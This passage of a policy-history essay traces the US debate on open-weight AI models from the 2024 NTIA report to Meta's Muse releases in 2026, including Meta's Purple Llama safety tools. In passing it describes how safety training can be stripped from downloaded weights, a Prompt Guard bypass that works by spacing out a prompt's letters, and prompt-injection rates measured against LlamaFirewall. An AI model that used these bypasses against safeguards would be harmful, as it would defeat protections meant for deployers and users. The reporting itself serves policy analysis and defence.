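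The report recommended monitoring while keeping the power to restrict future classes of model, because "there is not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restrictions, or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified (p. 40). It added that banning release would cut off much of the evidence needed. It also favored some public support for open models, such as research funding and possibly subsidies (p. 47).

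That last argument has a drawback, because a release that provides evidence of serious harm cannot be undone. The NTIA recognized this problem, writing that most research examines models after their release, so proof of a danger might arrive only once the dangerous model was public (p. 11). It also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks (p. 40). In effect, release remained the default while the government built that capacity.

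### How the monitoring was supposed to work

The NTIA proposed to deal with late evidence by monitoring closed models. Open models tend to match the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years, so testing today's leading closed model gives some warning of what people will soon be able to download. The NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it continually (p. 43). Meta had told the NTIA that nobody could estimate the interval in general because it depended on too many things, including developers' business models.

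The NTIA's report, which had gone to the White House the week before publication, described American open models as less powerful than closed ones (p. 22). By the time it was published, that gap was already small. As McKay pointed out in *NTIA Recommends Monitoring, But Not Restricting Open-Weight AI Models*, Meta had released Llama 3.1 a week earlier, and its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, rivalled the best closed models and beat them on some tests.

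For each danger, the NTIA wanted the government to choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses (pp. 42 and 43). It said the government should consider restrictions when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits (p. 45). An appendix gives an example, meant as an illustration and not as policy, in which the danger is that AI enables more people to build a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person would need to build it with a model's help, ranging from a specialised doctorate to none. The other is how easily that person could get the materials, ranging from having to use heavily regulated suppliers to buying them at a local shop.

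The two indicators form a grid of 16 cases (p. 50). In three of them, the government would do nothing, for example if only a specialist with a doctorate could make the weapon and the materials were heavily regulated. In 11, the government could restrict certain models, and in two of those this is the only possible response. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

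The remaining response on the list is tighter security when customers retrain closed models through a company's own service. The list includes nothing like a filter that deployers install, and someone building a weapon would have no reason to use one.

### What the NTIA wrote about safeguards

Several passages go against Meta's position. Under the executive order, a model could count as dangerous even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse (p. 6), so safety training or a bundled filter could not take a model out of the NTIA's remit.

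On public safety, the NTIA wrote that direct access to weights lets people "strip these safety features" (p. 14). It cited *BadLlama*, which concerns safety training, but the NTIA's own examples of safety features were content filters, lists of forbidden phrases, and shields against prompts meant to evade the other two. This is imprecise because such filters often run outside the model, as Llama Guard does, in which case a person who downloads only the chatbot has no filter to remove.

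The report also compared open models with closed ones that people use through a company's service (API). The company can check the data that customers submit for further training, or mix in examples that preserve the model's refusals. The NTIA wrote that these measures do not reliably work on open weights. It said scientific knowledge of how well different safeguards work was limited, and thought closed models might turn out to have significant extra protection (p. 14). Meta wanted policy to give little weight to the difference between open and closed release, but the NTIA did not rule out that the difference was large.

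An earlier passage in the report weakens Meta's argument more. People who remove an open model's safeguards can share the altered copy, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques" (p. 8). Meta had conceded only that "a sophisticated and resourced developer" could remove its guardrails. But if one such developer publishes the altered model, others can download it without needing the skill or resources to remove the guardrails themselves.

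The NTIA thought only one measure, weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, might work against dangers to the public from open weights (p. 14). It cited research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose selected information. The developer has to do this inside the model, so it adds to the share of the work that Meta was trying to keep small.

Other passages favour Meta. Like Meta's Responsible Use Guide, the NTIA report argued that a company with a particular product can fit safeguards to it better than a general developer can. Its example was a therapy chatbot, whose maker can add filters for harmful mental health advice that a general developer might not foresee (p. 18). But the report cited no source for the example and gave no evidence of how often deployers add such safeguards.

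The NTIA report also adopted CISA's distinction between intended and unwanted harm, and called it promising that unwanted harm is easier to prevent (p. 17). That supports the purpose of CyberSecEval's insecure-code test.

The report's strongest support for Meta's case is its advice to consider whether a risk "is better addressed with interventions in downstream pathways" than through the availability of weights (p. 43). The NTIA expected the most effective measures to lie downstream of the weights in many cases (p. 46). This resembles Meta's call to focus on deployment, but the NTIA's examples are different. They include controls on dangerous materials, moderation on social platforms, email filters, protection of personal data, and support for victims. Unlike Llama Guard, these measures can work even when whoever runs the model is hostile. The NTIA supported Meta's view that rules on weights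 are often the wrong instrument, but it did not support the alternative Meta chose.

NTIA also agreed with Meta that existing law already applies to some harmful uses. A company that uses a model in lending or health care is subject to the same federal civil rights laws whether the model is open or closed (p. 27).

### The absence of Purple Llama

The NTIA did not name Purple Llama, Llama Guard or CyberSecEval anywhere in its report's text, appendix or 286 notes. It cited Meta's submission in two notes. Note 30 lists Meta as one of 17 commenters in favour of judging open models by marginal risk, and note 32 cites Meta's doubts about estimating how far open models lag behind closed ones.

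The NTIA cited other sources in several places where it could have mentioned the Purple Llama tools. When it wrote that organisations had published toolkits for cyber-defence, it cited a guide by the security company Wiz and an article about the OWASP AI Exchange project (note 71). For open-source tools that help outsiders audit AI systems, it cited Mozilla (note 75). On benchmarks that open models had helped to create, it quoted a list of five from MLCommons, none of them Meta's (note 196).

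In note 253, the NTIA wrote that several developers had set out frameworks for detecting and reducing risks, which might become the basis of industry-wide norms. Its examples were OpenAI's Preparedness work and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which concern what a company should do as its models become more dangerous. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private. Meta had repeatedly declined to name a level of ability at which it would withhold a model, so it had no comparable document for the NTIA to cite.

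The NTIA's omission of Meta's safety tools does not mean it rejected them. Its staff had hundreds of comments to read, and they may have read Meta's pages on the tools and found them irrelevant. A general reluctance to name companies' products cannot explain the omission, given the notes above and how often the NTIA named Llama models. It described Llama 2 as a possible aid to criminals stealing login details (p. 16), a help to research on training methods (p. 18) and a model that others had imitated (p. 20).

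### Meta's requests and the outcome

The table sets Meta's recommendations, and two other positions from its submission, beside the NTIA's advice.

| What Meta asked for | What the NTIA advised |
|---|---|
| Minimal restrictions on open models | Agreed for now. No restrictions on current models, but the government should be ready to restrict later ones. |
| Attention to responsible development of all models, not to release | Agreed in part. Manage the risks of open and closed models alike, but monitor open weights as a distinct concern. |
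| Money and speed for the US AI Safety Institute | Agreed on the purpose. The institute should test leading models, and the government needs more expertise. No budget for the institute. |
| Common standards first, with no mandatory benchmarks yet | Agreed on standards. Also wanted thresholds that could trigger government action. |
| No new binding rules "at this time" | Disagreed in part. Encourage audits, disclosure and transparency, and compel them if appropriate. |
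| Bipartisan legislation on national standards | No such recommendation. Mentioned Congress as a possible source of power to restrict models. |
| Open source as part of foreign and trade policy | Largely agreed. Lead international diplomacy on open models while limiting misuse. |
| Protection from foreign governments that discriminate against American companies | No matching recommendation. |
| Feedback on the Partnership on AI's release guidance | None. Cited the Partnership's own comment in two notes. |

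The clearest disagreement is over audits. The NTIA's summary recommends requiring them "if appropriate" for dual-use foundation models, open or closed (p. 3). The detailed recommendation is narrower. Where it has the legal authority, the government would require audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, because they indicate what capabilities are coming (p. 41). Meta would have gained from this version, since the strictest requirement would have fallen on its competitors.

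The NTIA's proposals would still have affected Meta. The agency also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights become public, and to publish the results as far as possible (p. 41). It referred to its earlier advice to use independent audits rather than rely only on companies' self-assessments (note 262). When Meta runs CyberSecEval on a Llama model, that is a self-assessment.

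### The reactions

The government presented its advice as more favorable to open weights than the NTIA's analysis warranted. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. The fact sheet listed research and risk indicators as ways to collect evidence, but left out the compulsory audits in the full report's first recommendation. In the NTIA's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness".

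Press coverage followed this lead. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* reported that the agency had found that weights should be publicly available, which is stronger than finding that the evidence does not yet justify restricting them. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*, kept the qualification "right now". He quoted Alan Davidson, the head of the NTIA, who contrasted the previous year's "strong narrative about risk" with "a more balanced view" that recognised the benefits of openness. Arguments from Meta and many others contributed to the shift Davidson described, though he did not mention safety tools.

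Meta appears to have published no response. But the AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM launched in December 2023, welcomed the report in a statement and said it was particularly encouraged by the advice against restrictions. Darío Gil, IBM's research director, told Nextgov that the report should speed up investment in open-source AI.

The civil society groups that had defended open models were also pleased. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute approved of the focus on marginal risk. He noted that the evidence remained uncertain and called the plan to collect more the right starting point for policy. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open access to technology, said that many of the supposed reasons for restricting weights lacked concrete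 evidence. He also welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity to monitor AI. Neither treated developers' own safety tools as a substitute for that capacity.

Opponents of open release seem to have published little or nothing in reply, probably in part because some of the more worried commenters had not asked for immediate restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, for example, had wanted the government to prepare export controls but not to impose them yet (note 216), and the NTIA's advice gave it much of that. Other commenters got less of what they wanted. Anthony Barrett had proposed that developers first offer a model through controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm (note 228). The NTIA listed staged release among the measures a government could impose, but left the decision with developers such as Meta.

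## The argument after the NTIA report, and changes in Meta's release policy (July 2024 to December 2026)

On 23 July 2024, a week before the NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, and Mark Zuckerberg defended the decision in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Over the next two years, Meta opposed a California bill and refused to sign a European code. In April 2026, it launched its best model without publishing the weights.

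### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg divided the harms of AI into unintentional and intentional, much as CISA had done that spring. His overall view, quoted in Transformer, was that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives".

He gave two reasons for expecting open models to cause less unintentional harm. The first was that more people can examine them, and Time reported that he thought such scrutiny had made open-source software more secure. The second was that Llama combined with safety systems such as Llama Guard would probably be safer than closed models. This was the only part of his argument that drew on Purple Llama. He compared a filtered open model with closed models as if they were unfiltered, although OpenAI and its competitors also filter prompts and answers. He cited no test comparing the two.

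Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quoted Zuckerberg's further claim that unintentional harm "covers the majority of concerns people have around AI". If that were true, filters would matter a great deal. But the concerns he counted included catastrophes such as a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Meta did not design Llama Guard to stop such a model.

In his argument about intentional harm, Zuckerberg no longer relied on the safety tools. He argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so they should be compared with what people can find using a search engine. For later models that might go further, he relied on a balance of power, in which governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to hold back criminals, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. He wrote that Meta already did this on its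 social networks, where its larger systems catch people using smaller ones.

The analogy suits spam and fake accounts, because the defender controls the platform where the attacks happen. It is much weaker for a biological attack, because a government with a thousand times more computing power than the attacker still has to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg thought that closing models would not keep them from hostile states, because spies could steal a file small enough to fit on a thumb drive.

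Meta now offered some evidence on marginal risk, which its submission to the NTIA had lacked. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which 62 Meta employees attempted hacking exercises with and without the model. Other volunteers, in pairs, planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta's researchers found no significant advantage for people with the model over people with only the internet. Experiments this small can miss a moderate effect, but they are the right kind of test for marginal risk.

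Meta also tested phishing, which it had cited to the NTIA as an example without measuring it. In *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), its researchers had models carry on deceptive conversations with simulated victims. The largest Llama 3.1 model was moderately persuasive, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers recommended that companies hosting the model in good faith monitor its use and install filters such as Llama Guard 3.

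Meta published *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) alongside the release of Llama 3.1. Meta's new filter, Llama Guard 3, used MLCommons's hazard categories and added one for the abuse of code-running tools. The use of a shared list partly supports what Meta had told the NTIA about standardisation. The Llama 3.1 licence also dropped the ban on using Llama's output to improve other models, provided that those models' names began with "Llama", so other developers could now train on the filter's classifications.

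A second tool, Prompt Guard, was a small classifier for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attack that Simon Willison had criticised Meta for neglecting. Within a week Aman Priyanshu, of the security company Robust Intelligence, found that almost any attack would get past it if the attacker put spaces between the letters of the prompt.

Zuckerberg wrote that giving Llama away did not cost Meta revenue because selling access to models was not its business. According to Time, he also suggested that closed developers' warnings about open models might reflect a conflict of interest, because those companies sell access to their models.

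### California and responsibility for modified copies

While the NTIA was writing its report, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. By Meta's figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill would have applied to a successor but not to any model Meta had released.

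The important clauses for open-weight developers concerned copies altered by other people. Under the final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations took over the developer's duties. After any smaller change, the original developer remained responsible. If someone had cheaply stripped the safety training from a covered Llama model, as Gade and colleagues had done with Llama 2, Meta would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from the altered copy.

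Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote to Wiener that summer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he objected to a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The first complaint repeated what Meta had told the NTIA about benchmarks. The second depended on Meta's earlier concession that it could not control weights after their release.

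Opponents' broader argument, as summarised by Fortune (2024), was that the bill regulated models instead of their uses and left developers afraid of liability for what customers did with them. Wiener called it "a light touch, basic safety bill". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that he also told an audience of start-up founders that he supported open source. Critics there worried that companies like Meta would stop releasing weights, and that start-ups that could not afford to train their own models would suffer most.

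The two sides largely agreed that no known safeguard reliably survived retraining by a determined user. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer with a sufficiently dangerous model might therefore have no lawful way to publish it. Meta considered the duty unrealistic for this reason, while the bill's supporters thought this was why the duty was needed. Purple Llama's tools could not have resolved the disagreement, because Meta would have been responsible for copies whose owners had chosen not to use them.

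In August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited the NTIA's recommendation to monitor open weights and not restrict them for now. She also warned that companies might leave California or hold back models, and pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Lofgren was using a federal finding of insufficient evidence to argue against a state law, although the NTIA had also asked the government to prepare for restrictions.

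The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His second reason resembled Meta's call to regulate deployment, though he gave no opinion on Meta's tools.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose work led to a narrower bill, SB 53. A California State Senate press release described it as turning the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not make them answer for other people's modified copies, so Meta had won on the point that mattered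 most to open release. Local News Matters (2024) had noted that the long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google that year said little about whistleblowers.

### Federal guidance and a Chinese military project

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published draft voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The institute asked developers to predict how people might misuse a planned model, measure that risk, and deploy the model only once the risk was under control. It warned that developers can do little to stop misuse after weights become widely available, so they have to do most of this work before release.

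This put more of the responsibility on the developer than Meta wanted. A second draft, in January 2025, moved somewhat towards Meta's position by giving more attention to marginal risk, open models and the duties of other companies in the supply chain. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order under which the institute had been working.

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, described adapting a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They wrote that it performed about 90 per cent as well as GPT-4 but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters found no proof that the army had put the tool into service.

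Meta told Reuters that any military use by China was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which at the time banned all military use. It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, its head of AI research, doubted that the project had achieved much, because the researchers had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue.

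Pineau's point about marginal risk is reasonable. The reply about the licence shows how little the licence could do, since Meta could not take the model back. Llama Guard was also irrelevant, because the researchers wanted ChatBIT to answer military questions.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, which it presented as a way to strengthen the United States against its competitors. National rivalry had been a prominent argument in Meta's submission to the NTIA, and from this point it replaced the argument about safety tools in most of what Meta said to Washington.

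### Meta sets a limit

On 3 February 2025 Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which explained when it would consider a model too dangerous to release. Meta had declined to say this for almost two years, but it had promised to write the framework when it signed a set of international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Meta defined catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and graded models by whether they could help someone cause one. It would release a model graded moderate, withhold one graded high, and stop developing one graded critical.

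The test was narrow because a model reached the upper grades only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines such a model as an essential controlling factor in the outcome. Meta's model would be hard to call essential if a rival's model could do the same job. Still, Meta had now committed to withholding some models, as Blumenthal and Hawley had urged it to consider in 2023.

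In April Meta released Llama Guard 4 and LlamaFirewall. Llama Guard 4, which came out with the Llama 4 models, could check images as well as text, though it later did worse than its predecessor in the tests by Wu and colleagues. LlamaFirewall was a more ambitious project for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as reading email or running code. It combines a new version of Prompt Guard, a checker for insecure code, and a model that reads an agent's reasoning to see whether it has strayed from the user's request. In the paper introducing it, Meta's researchers reported that two of these parts together cut the success rate of prompt injections in a standard test from 17.6 per cent to 1.75 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7 per cent to 42.7 per cent.

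This is the Purple Llama tool that best fits its purpose, because prompt injection harms the same companies that would install the defence. But as the tools became better at protecting deployers, they had less to do with the original dispute over weights.

### Washington and Brussels in 2025

The Trump administration adopted the policy Meta preferred without relying on the tools. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that whether to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It valued open models because small companies can use them without depending on a supplier, businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and they could spread American values if they became the world's standard. It did not include deployers' ability to make open models safe among these reasons,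 and the plan does not name Purple Llama.

Export policy had already favored open weights before Trump took office. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they complied with the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed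 it.

Some of Purple Llama's work would have counted as safeguards under the code's safety chapter, which gives examples such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs and offering tools that help others reduce the risks. Another example is keeping the weights private at first. But signatories promise that their safeguards will withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining, taking into account how they release the model. A developer could therefore offer Llama Guard as one safeguard among several, but would have trouble showing that an optional filter was robust against someone who deletes it.

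A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means. Kaplan publicly objected that the code created legal uncertainty and overreached, but he did not argue that it undervalued Meta's safety tools.

### From Llama to Muse

Fortune (2025) wrote that the industry saw Llama 4 as a flop, amid suspicions that its test scores were inflated, and that Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's were overtaking it. Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the new group was discussing whether to abandon Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favor of a closed model. Meta had postponed Behemoth because it performed poorly in internal tests.

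On 30 July Zuckerberg published a short essay on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta had never released everything. He said he was hesitant because some models were now so large that publishing them might mainly help competitors, and because systems close to superintelligence would raise different safety problems.

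Meta's main releases since the NTIA report are as follows.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own app, with a private trial for selected outside developers |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, permissive licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No decision on weights at launch |
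| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Meta's paid coding service and its interface for developers |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, with some commercial restrictions |

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed launch of Muse Spark a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta partly reversed this pivot in August. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer was light enough to run on a personal computer, and that Zuckerberg promised developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. After Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3.

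Meta kept the promise on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at any moment. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. Seven hosting companies, including Together AI and Groq, offered it on the first day.

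Meta mentioned no filter in its announcement, either for the hosting companies or for people running the model at home. It said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and that the results were strong. Meta also recommended software for customising the model, and PyTorch listed support for further training among the features of the launch. Customisation is one of the main benefits of open weights, but a user could remove the model's refusals with the same software.

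### How Meta tested an open release in 2026

Meta had revised its framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. According to the change log, Meta now assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, meaning that the model would be a material factor, instead of whether it would uniquely enable one. This makes a high grade easier to reach, but the consequences are milder. A high grade used to mean "do not release" and now means "deploy with mitigations", and a critical grade changed from "stop" to "develop with mitigations". In both cases Meta must first show that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

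Meta counts an outcome as a new risk if people could not cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Unlike the NTIA's test, Meta's excludes earlier open models from the baseline, so on paper a series of small increases in risk would still count.

When Meta might publish a model's weights, it assumes that an attacker could retrain the model. Its cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta grades its risk as moderate or lower. For a planned open release, Meta repeats the tests after training the model further to bring out its abilities. If a model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta gives it harder tasks, such as breaking into a corporate network of several machines without setting off an alarm, and treats it as high-risk until it has the results.

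This is a large change from March 2024, when Meta argued to the NTIA that policy should not focus on release. Meta's own procedure now requires tougher tests for releasing weights than for a closed launch. A model might pass the tests for use in Meta's app, where Meta can filter and monitor it, but fail the tests for release as a download.

Other parts are less demanding. Meta's example standard for biological risks requires a model above the moderate grade to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when attackers use typical tricks. A model could meet this standard and still give those attackers unsafe answers to up to six questions in ten. Meta says it may raise these figures where the risks are greater, but the example includes no separate figure for models that users can retrain.

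Purple Llama has a modest place in the framework. Meta writes that it deploys LlamaFirewall to detect prompt injection, links to Prompt Guard 2 in the Purple Llama code repository, and mentions two newer cybersecurity benchmarks for defenders. It does not mention Llama Guard. In 2026 Meta still used and recommended some of the tools to protect systems that it or another deployer runs, but it did not use them to argue that open weights were safe to release. Meta also appears to have published no successor to Llama Guard 4, which independent researchers were still testing in 2026.

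The launch of Muse Spark showed that system-level safety works best when the developer runs the model itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits the model's refusals of weapons-related requests to filtered training data, safety training and "system-level guardrails". Because Meta hosted the model, nobody else could switch those guardrails off.

### Safety or business

A company could keep its newest model closed for either safety or business reasons, so the choice of what to withhold does not by itself show the motive. Meta's explanations help only a little. When it launched Muse Spark, it did not mention the weights or give a reason for keeping them. It reported that the model was within safe margins for all the serious risks it had measured, "given its deployment context". With that qualification, the same model might still have fallen outside those margins if released for download,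 but Meta did not say so.

The commercial evidence is stronger. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not sell access to them. By October 2026 Meta was selling access to its most capable models through a developer interface and a coding service with paying subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). This gave it the same financial interest in closed models that Zuckerberg had attributed to its competitors. He had also told investors in 2025 that publishing a very large model might mostly help rivals.

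The timing fits as well. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 six weeks after version 1.3 and three days after it launched Muse Wonder, so it already had better models to sell. It released the small Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence, but the larger Muse Spark Open has commercial terms that let "many developers", not all, use it for free. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, traced the pivot to the disappointing reception of the Llama models and the new team that Zuckerberg hired afterwards.

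Still, some of what Meta did is hard to explain by business interests alone. It gave the open version extra safety training, which cost money and won it few customers, and it wrote rules that set harder tests for open releases. Delaying an open release by several months may also do some good if defenders can use stronger closed models in the meantime to prepare for what the open one can do. Business interests probably determined which models Meta withheld, and safety concerns affected how it prepared the ones it published. That conclusion would change if Meta reported that a particular model had passed its tests for closed use but failed those for open release.

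Zuckerberg's account of safety also changed. In 2024 he expected wide access to let large institutions check small criminals. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety", but the danger he describes is that a few institutions will control superintelligence. The 2024 argument works only if powerful institutions stay ahead, while the 2026 one warns against letting them get too far ahead. An open model can serve either purpose, but it would be difficult to maximise both at once.

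### The rules in December 2026

The United States still leaves the decision to developers in practice, as the release of Muse Spark Open shows. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg nonetheless asked for lower barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. According to ABC News, he also defended distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, saying that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Meta's first two Llama licences for commercial use had forbidden the use of distillation to train rival models.

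California's SB 53 is the most direct legal constraint on how Meta prepares a release. Several additions to Meta's 2026 framework closely match its provisions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whistleblower protections, and reports to authorities on risks from models used inside the company. The law's duties apply to both open and closed models.

Constantin explained that in the European Union, developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from part of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify, because a model of its size is likely to exceed the training threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence with commercial restrictions as open source. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's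 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
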